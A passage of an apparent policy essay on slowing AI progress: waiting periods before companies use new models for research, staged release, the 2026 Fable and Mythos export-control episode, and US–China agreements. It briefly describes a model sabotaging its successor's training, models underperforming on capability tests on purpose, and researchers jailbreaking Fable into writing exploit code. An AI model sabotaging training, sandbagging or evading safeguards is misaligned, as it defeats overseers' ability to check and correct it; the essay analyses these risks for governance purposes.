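| Total | 265 | 349 | 715 |

The 14-day wait adds only 16% to the time for the first model but nearly doubles it for the sixth. A fixed wait becomes longer relative to the work as the loop speeds up, which is when people most need the time. The 75-day wait, in the middle of Amodei's range, roughly cancels the acceleration, since the sixth model then takes as long as the first would have without a wait.

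The difference is even greater in the long run. Without a wait, infinitely many generations would fit into 90/(1 − 0.7) = 300 days, which is the vertical curve that Ord described. With a 14-day wait, each generation takes more than 14 days, so a year has room for at most 26. This limit can be calculated from the length of the wait alone, without knowing the returns to research effort. That is a large part of the appeal of waiting periods, because estimates of *r* are too rough to build a safeguard on.

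### Research goes on during the wait

This calculation greatly overstates the delay, because neither Amodei's law nor Anthropic's trial stops research during the wait. Researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one, as Gould and Bostock point out.

The toy case can be adjusted for this. If the shorter cycles come entirely from faster research, each model works about 1.43 times as fast as its predecessor. During a 14-day wait, the predecessor does what the new model would have done in 9.8 days. The wait therefore delays research by 4.2 days instead of 14, and six waits delay it by 25 days instead of 84.

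Longer waits also start to overlap. With a 75-day wait, the company finishes its third model before it may use the second, so it spends part of each wait building models that will also have to wait. The table gives the time to train six models under both assumptions. The last row covers a stricter rule from the AI Futures Project, assuming that the company's earlier models followed the same pattern.

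| Wait | Six models if all work stops | Six models if older models carry on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 days | 265 days |
| 14 days | 349 days | 290 days |
| 75 days | 715 days | 379 days |
| Nine months | 1,885 days | 580 days |

The curve still can't become vertical, because research on any given day depends on models at least as old as the waiting period. But the limit of 26 generations a year no longer applies, so progress can become extremely fast.

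A more detailed forecast gives similar figures. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and those for the legal wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

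Gould and Bostock used the same model slightly differently, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent support. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The toy case, which leaves out chips, experiments and almost everything else, gives a delay of 114 days for a 75-day wait and 25 days for a 14-day wait. This suggests that the forecasts depend less on the model's details than on the fact that last month's AI is nearly as good as this month's.

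All these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock make this comparison, and it is the strongest criticism of his proposal because it uses his own standard.

In the same model, the effect of the pretraining delay is only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. The company can keep improving its existing models, and the postponed run will benefit from whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

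Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the forecast is right, Anthropic is giving up much less of its lead than that suggests. It may still lose customers by selling an older model for longer. The forecast also doesn't measure the delay's other purpose, protecting the model's weights, which a company can't do once somebody has stolen them.

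Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably speak up if the delay were a sham. Embedded evaluators could check whether the delay was real by looking at the training schedule from before the decision.

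Moving staff from capability research to safety work is less conspicuous but may matter as much. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. This slows capability research and puts more people on the work that the delay is meant to allow time for. The slowing effect will fade as AI takes over more of the research.

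### Only models at least nine months old

Before Amodei's second essay, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This waiting period is several times longer than the one Amodei suggests. In the toy case, it increases the time needed for six models from 265 days to 580.

The group thinks such a rule would allow faster progress than its limits on research compute would at lower capability levels, and slower progress at higher ones. That fits the argument for slowing down late. The group also likes some of the rule's side effects.

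One reason for a waiting period is the risk of sabotage. A model that wanted its successor to share its goals would have to tamper with the successor's training. If the only AI working on that training is nine months old, a model capable of tampering does not get the opportunity until people have had nine months to learn what it is like.

Under the nine-month rule, the public would also get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, so people outside the company could see what AI could do before it changed the pace of research. Companies now have reason to do the opposite and keep their best model for themselves while it speeds up their work.

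The rule should also be easier for sceptics to accept. If Naam is right that the loop is far too weak to sustain itself, a company loses little by using an older model for research. The rule is a heavy burden only if there is an intelligence explosion to slow down, and few other safeguards have this property.

The main disadvantage of a waiting period is that safety researchers would also have to work with old models unless the rule exempted them. Anthropic's trial has such an exemption, but a company can use any exemption to hide capability research. The AI Futures Project also considered limiting the measured capability of the models used for research instead of their age. This would target the danger more directly, but it would bring back all the problems of capability tests, including models that underperform on purpose. A model can't make itself appear nine months old, although the company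 that trained it could give a false date.

### What counts as using a model for research

In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a collection of reactions to an open letter by AI company employees, one sympathetic commenter admits to having no idea how to measure the speed limit. A waiting period solves part of this problem, since days are easy to count. Lawmakers would still have to decide which models must wait, when the period starts, and what a company may not do with a model in the meantime.

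annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out answers to all three. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", which invites a company to train a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last. annawang would therefore compare every model with the last one that completed its wait. Suppose the threshold is a 10% gain on some scale and each new model gains 4%. The first two escape, but the third is 12.5% better than the last model to complete its wait, so it has to wait as well. A minimum level would exempt harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty.

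It is harder to define when the clock starts, because training is gradual. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In annawang's scheme, the clock starts for each checkpoint the developer wants to use when the developer sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, so a company can't register an early version and then use a stronger one. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, which could be stolen, but does need a way to check which checkpoint the company is running.

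The wait would start at 10 days. It might rise to 90 because, according to annawang, some faults of more capable models take longer to appear, such as those that emerge in swarms, in very long tasks or through memory. If a model goes wrong only after a month of accumulated memories, a 14-day test won't catch it. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

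A stricter version would also forbid the company from training the next checkpoint during the wait. That would bring the delay closer to the long delays in the toy case. annawang decided against it because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better algorithms would accumulate during the wait and create an overhang.

The proposals differ most on what a company may not do with a new model during the waiting period. annawang would ban all internal use except safety testing. An auditor could enforce this fairly easily, because any other use would be a violation. But the company also couldn't use the model for harmless work, such as accounting. Amodei and the AI Futures Project would restrict only AI research, so somebody would have to decide what counts as AI research. Borderline cases could include fixing a bug in software that also runs training experiments,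 grading the answers that a later model learns from, and improving a method for making AI follow instructions, which makes AI both safer and more useful.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to judge a model's activity with practice. It would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It also suggests combining the rule with reserving a share of compute for published safety research. New models could then do safety research only within that share, where everyone could see the results.

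A company can also undermine a waiting period by selling the model before the period ends. Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic, so if Anthropic released a model during the 14 days, a rival could immediately use that model for AI research. The AI Futures Project's wording avoids this because it covers all AI research, whoever trained the model. Enforcing it would require records of what every frontier company uses AI for, including other companies' models, much like the records needed to enforce a limit on research compute.

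### Slowing down or stopping

In September the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he had been too generous and should have said 85. The toy case supports his revised figure. If older models carry on during the wait, a 14-day wait per model cuts the average speed by about 9%, from 90 km/h to 82. A 75-day wait cuts it to 63, and the nine-month rule to 41.

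Slowing AI development doesn't help if researchers never learn where the danger lies, so the disagreement is partly about whether they can learn enough along the way. Amodei thinks they can, because he regards current models as an almost endless source of insight into what makes AI go wrong. He opposes a full pause because it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei claims careful work will make AI turn out well but doesn't argue for it. The objection is fair, and the modelled delays make it more serious, because safety research has to progress faster if a waiting period adds less time.

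Lifland and his colleagues don't expect it to progress that fast. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows. They want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as the competition permitted. Because the pause is temporary and leads to pacing, their goal is closer to Amodei's than the argument suggests. They support his waiting period but want it to be longer.

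Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explained why a company that takes the danger seriously might refuse to stop alone. Suppose it thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly itself, but only 60% if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping would lower the chance to 60%. The argument depends on the company's judgement that it is safer than its rivals, which every company has an incentive to believe. Like Vinge's argument about bans, it has little force against a rule that binds everyone. Amodei wants government support for coordination, partly because some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without it.

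The choice between pausing and pacing also depends partly on which safeguard works better when nobody knows how large the danger is. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He compares pacing to keeping the brakes working and not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, or at least not one that nobody can turn off.

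A government can apply an adjustable brake lightly while the evidence is uncertain and tighten it as the evidence becomes clearer, whereas the full burden of a pause has to be justified from the first day. As with limits on compute, companies have less reason to fight a brake than a shutdown, and releasing it gradually avoids a sudden jump. Lifland sees even the 14-day wait as useful practice, because auditors and companies will find out which definitions fail while little depends on them.

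Slowing down may even help progress. Yudkowsky noted that pausing a program's self-improvement would be useful for ordinary engineering, because programmers sometimes need to make coordinated changes without the system changing while they work. Similarly, a company that finds a fault in a model before using it to build the next one doesn't have to track the fault down in both. These benefits probably justify a short wait on commercial grounds alone, but not a wait of nine months.

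However, an adjustable limit works only if someone tightens it. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait, but the evidence for doing so would arrive slowly, and the companies would dispute it. Yudkowsky's counter avoided this problem by tightening automatically whenever improvements came faster than people could check them. A waiting period could do something similar. In the original toy case, a 90-day minimum between models would add nothing to the first cycle, 27 days to the second and 75 to the sixth, without any new decision.

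Even that rule would limit only the time between steps. A company could skip several models and start using a far stronger one after the 90 days. A true speed limit would also have to limit the size of each step. If each model could do research at most 1.43 times as fast as its predecessor, with at least 90 days between them, AI researchers could become at most about four times as fast in a year. To enforce that, regulators would need a reliable measure of how good a model is at AI research, which companies and outside evaluators are finding the hardest thing to measure.

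## Releasing systems in stages

Staged release governs when people outside a company may use its model, whereas a waiting period governs when the company may use it for research. The developer gives a new system to a small group first, or gives everyone a weaker version, and then widens access in steps. If the first users find something harmful, the developer can fix it or stop, and people who don't have the system yet get time to adapt or object.

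How much a stage reveals depends partly on its size. If a model does something dangerous once in a million sessions, a first group that runs 100,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a group that runs three million has a 95% chance. A small first stage therefore catches common faults but misses most rare ones. It also reveals little about misuse if the developer has picked users it trusts.

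### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI made the method well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came out in February, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

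In the meantime, OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It also gave outside researchers access to the model to study whether people believed its text, whether software could detect that text, and how terrorists might use the model. Some forum users discussed misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement. They had less to say about states and sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

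Holding a model back limits access only until someone else builds an equivalent, and OpenAI had described GPT-2 well enough for others to do so. A student in Munich rebuilt it but decided not to publish. Students at Brown University independently built a similar model and released it, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI mostly couldn't find out how far such efforts had got, so it chose release dates without knowing how long its lead would last.

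### Frequent small steps

OpenAI later explained its earlier caution differently. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden jump, in which case the only way to practise was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, which it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that gradual change gives people and institutions time to adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are fairly low.

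OpenAI's experience gives this some support. After offering its models to outside developers for two years, the company reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Laboratory tests are unlikely to reveal a kind of misuse that nobody in the laboratory has thought of.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a coauthor of the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). The report supports him, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps and used what it learned from the smaller models to decide about releasing the larger ones. That process is hard to distinguish from iterative deployment.

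More importantly, Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that precautions which worked on one model may fail on the next. When progress is exponential, a developer who waits for visible harm will respond too late. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive.

The theory also assumes that progress is slow enough for small steps to be far apart. If progress were ten times faster, a company that releases a model every two months would need to release one every six days to keep the steps equally small. Six days is too short a time to learn much about a model or to pass a law about it.

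### One model, two versions

In 2026 Anthropic began to let some users do more with a model than others. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cyberdefenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone with the safeguards on. The public got most of the restricted model's abilities in under three months, compared with nine months for GPT-2.

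Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers. If a request appears to concern cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The restricted stage is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good tool. That works only if they make the repairs before a comparable model becomes available elsewhere.

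Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had kept the split for version 5.1, and the company kept it again for version 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can now use the restricted version, and the company is extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

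Because both versions are the same model, anyone who gets past the classifiers reaches the next stage without permission. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test before the launch.

### Government access before release

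The US government has tried to add its own stage. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier developers by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, who get it before the public. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says a May draft allowed 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14.

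During this period the government can test the model against classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Thirty days is enough to run prepared tests but probably too short for an open-ended investigation, since METR needed eleven weeks to assess the acceleration at Anthropic.

The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order sets up an official way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

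### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power instead, sending Anthropic a letter that imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, even its own foreign employees. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

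The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted by Cyber Daily. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

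Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The episode showed that a government can get a widely used model switched off almost at once if it runs on the developer's computers. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, this fuse blew unnecessarily, because attackers could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, though anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the government's general worry was misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. That worry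 may be justified even if this jailbreak was minor.

The order had two of the four parts of a fuse, an action and somebody to reset it, but no published measurement or limit. Anthropic is now drafting a possible measurement with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
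- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first.

OpenAI released its next model in stages for a similar reason. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations vetted by the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI thought cooperating was the best way to make the model more widely available, but it didn't want such vetting to become permanent.

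### Models that stay inside the company

These stages all control outsiders' access, but an intelligence explosion would run on models that companies use themselves. Those models may also be more dangerous than the released versions. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models change experimental code or start training runs.

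*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how three laws and a US federal bill deal with the internal use of AI systems. All four cover it at least partly, but each has large gaps.

| Rules | What they require for internal use | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and a review of risk assessments before a company uses a model "extensively" | No definition of "extensively", and no public report on a model until outsiders get it |
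| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably cover a model once the company puts it to work | No detailed report on a model until it goes on the market |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers must hand over code, data and weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody |

Even the quarterly summaries may be out of date. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but the company decides whether any single change was large enough to report. Regulators also can't easily discover what a company hasn't reported. Users, researchers and journalists notice faults in a released model, but they can't examine one that stays inside the company. Officials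 can demand documents only if they know there is something to ask about. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a step in that direction, but they are there because the company invited them.

Staged release can make this problem worse. Suppose a company finishes a model, gives the government access for 30 days, then trusted partners for another 60, and uses the model for AI research throughout. If research is running at five times its original pace, then before the public sees the model, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in 15 months at the original pace, and the public starts adapting to a system that is already out of date inside the company.

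The June export controls applied within Anthropic because they covered its foreign staff. But they restricted people by nationality rather than by activity, so American employees could still have used the same models to build the next ones.

### Putting the public first

One remedy is to ensure that the public has access to a model before its developer may use it for AI research. The AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month rule would probably have this effect, although it doesn't require a release.

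A stricter rule could start the nine months on the day of release. A company could then never use a model that was too dangerous to sell to build its successor. At present, a company that withholds a model for safety reasons loses sales but keeps the full benefit for its research, so it gives up relatively little and may even increase its lead. The stricter rule would remove that advantage, but it would also tempt companies to release a dangerous model early so that the nine months began sooner. The rule would therefore also need to require independent testing before release.

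Such a rule could still work despite the split between Fable and Mythos. Fable's classifiers restrict help with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry but not AI research in general, so its users could still find out how good the model is at AI research, the work that matters most for an intelligence explosion. A company that gave its own staff a much less restricted version would have to show that the two versions were equally good at AI research.

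### What a release gives away

The reversed order would also give rivals a new model before its developer could use it fully. Even an ordinary release shows competitors what is possible and gives them something to match. *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledges that deployment could accelerate "an unsafe race" and says that OpenAI would change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits.

Rivals can also copy a model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries. Fable therefore passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so that copiers learn from a weaker model. This may slow them down, but a distiller's questions can look much like a paying customer's. Copies may also lack the original's safeguards.

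Keeping a model inside the company prevents distillation but not theft. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing the American frontier helps with both, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is a reason to combine public-first release with a slowdown. If development continued at full speed, public-first release would mainly let foreign competitors use each new model for research before the company that built it could.

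Releasing a model's weights is a larger step than giving people access to it, because anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and pass it on. In 2022 Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, offering access first and the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw Fable because Anthropic controlled the computers it ran on. The department could not have recalled a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, so a developer has to do all its testing before it publishes the weights.

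### Discretion without published rules

When a government controls the stages, it also decides who benefits from them. Early access to a better model is worth a lot of money, and a long delay can ruin a product. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order became involuntary pre-approval within the month. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes case by case and never spells out the rules.

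The June controls bear this out. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress no other agencies had reviewed them and no such review was required. When the government lifted them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). That word could mean anything from security against hackers to political loyalty. Such a broad power lets an official act quickly in an emergency, but a company can't tell how to comply or whether its rivals are treated the same way.

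In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a narrower power. The government could block or reverse a release after tests by a qualified third party, but only for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three. The law would also have to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This is much closer to a fuse with a defined measurement. However, a power over releases would not apply to automated research inside a company, which helps explain why Amodei's later proposal also covers internal use.

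The choice of early users also needs protection from conflicts of interest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets a model first, because auditors chosen by a developer may fear losing access if they report something unflattering. Organisations vetted by a government have the same reason to keep quiet about the government's mistakes.

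Some secrecy is sensible, because a company that knew the exact questions in a classified benchmark could train its model to pass. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the limits, the procedure and its reasons for stopping a release. Without that information, outsiders can't object to the next step, and giving them that chance is one purpose of releasing systems in stages.

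## Agreements and threats between states

Most of the safeguards described so far bind developers in only one country. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable, but it has no such power over a model running in China. If one country's fuse stops development there while other countries continue, it may mainly change who leads, as Vinge argued about bans.

### How long one country can wait

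The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that to catch up if the United States halted, about a year, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. If both estimates are right, Chinese developers would advance at between a third and two thirds of the American pace without this help.

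Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it is safe, are less optimistic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

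The AI Futures Project still thinks a one-year slowdown would be worthwhile. China might voluntarily adopt similar rules, and if it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. American companies can't yet keep foreign intelligence services out, so using the slowdown to improve security might even leave the country further ahead later.

A lead of a few months becomes much more valuable during an intelligence explosion. Suppose two countries follow the growth model with *r* = 1.5, starting from sixfold gains a year, and one is six months behind the other.

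| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | How many times better the leader's software is |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pace | Starting pace | 2.4 |
| Twice | 1.3 times | 4 |
| Five times | Twice | 15 |
| Ten times | 2.5 times | 64 |

The gap would be smaller if the follower could steal or distil the leader's models. But both governments can foresee roughly what this table shows. That gives the leader a reason to keep going, and the follower a reason to seek a deal early or to sabotage the leader while the gap is still small.

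### The hotline

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the discussion.

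President Xi visited Washington a few days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but late that night the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement calls it AI throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

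Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. On November 10, Bessent described the channel as a plan and said the talks would cover how to assess models before deployment and keep people in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing it and planned to exchange testing practices.

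A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it is not a fuse, because it sets no limit and requires no response. If a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake it for an American cyberattack, and American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened. A country whose tripwire had just gone off could also use the hotline to warn the other what to look for.

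### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would go much further by banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models, including some trained above the limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country and govern it through an executive council, which could later admit other powers.

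Governments would enforce the limits by finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and monitoring how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Somebody with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval process but not easily break the ban.

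Better algorithms would undermine the limit on computing power. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could match one of today's 10^24 FLOP training runs in about seven weeks. The treaty would therefore also ban machine-learning research aimed at more capable general AI, and any research that would make verification harder, but it would exempt work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The ban could later extend to other approaches to AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing power would fail without it.

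The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But this estimate dates from 2025 and counts only people. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, and the treaty would allow people to keep running models like it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would be more invasive. A treaty signed today would probably need those controls from the start.

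If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the country's AI projects by other means. The halt would have no fixed end. Governments might lift it, for example, once alignment researchers had years of success at solving problems and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to take over.

The treaty also leaves the chips intact, so a country that withdrew could quickly start a large training run. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to react. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would deprive people of the AI they already use. They accept that there is not yet the political will for even the milder treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages.

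### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China let development continue slowly, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its members put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with such a deal.

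In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would trace existing chips through sales records, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and move all chips to licensed data centres where each side's auditors could inspect the other's work. They would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once AI was about as capable as the best human experts and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

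Companies would also have to publish what they do in their research data centres as they do it. But they would keep the weights of their best models private, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, because a secret project could use those weights to start its own intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo argues that continuous publication works better than monthly inspections, since a company could do a great deal between inspections. Rival companies would also have the expertise and motive to spot dangerous work that its developer had passed off as harmless.

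The plan's designers expect the two governments to find about 98.5% of all chips. They assume that China might hide the rest, and calculate that a secret project with that few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks such a project could reach one in two years should expect the big companies, with about 65 times as many chips, to reach one within months if there is no deal. This is a good argument for having a deal, but a weaker argument that the deal would be stable, because the deal would hold the big companies back while the secret project went as fast as it could.

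This is one reason the plan has a deadline of sorts. Another is that arms control agreements tend to collapse. The United States and Russia let their last nuclear arms treaty, New START, expire in 2026, after Russia had suspended its participation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States withdrew. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a deal that uses its decade over a complete halt that might end with nobody better prepared.

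### Destroying the chips if the deal collapses

Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, so they would have a large overhang of computing power if the deal collapsed. To address this, the group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. The new chips would need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's homeland. The owner would presumably destroy the chips rather than surrender them.

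Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, estimates how fast an intelligence explosion would be if nobody carried out the threat. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times as fast, one that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

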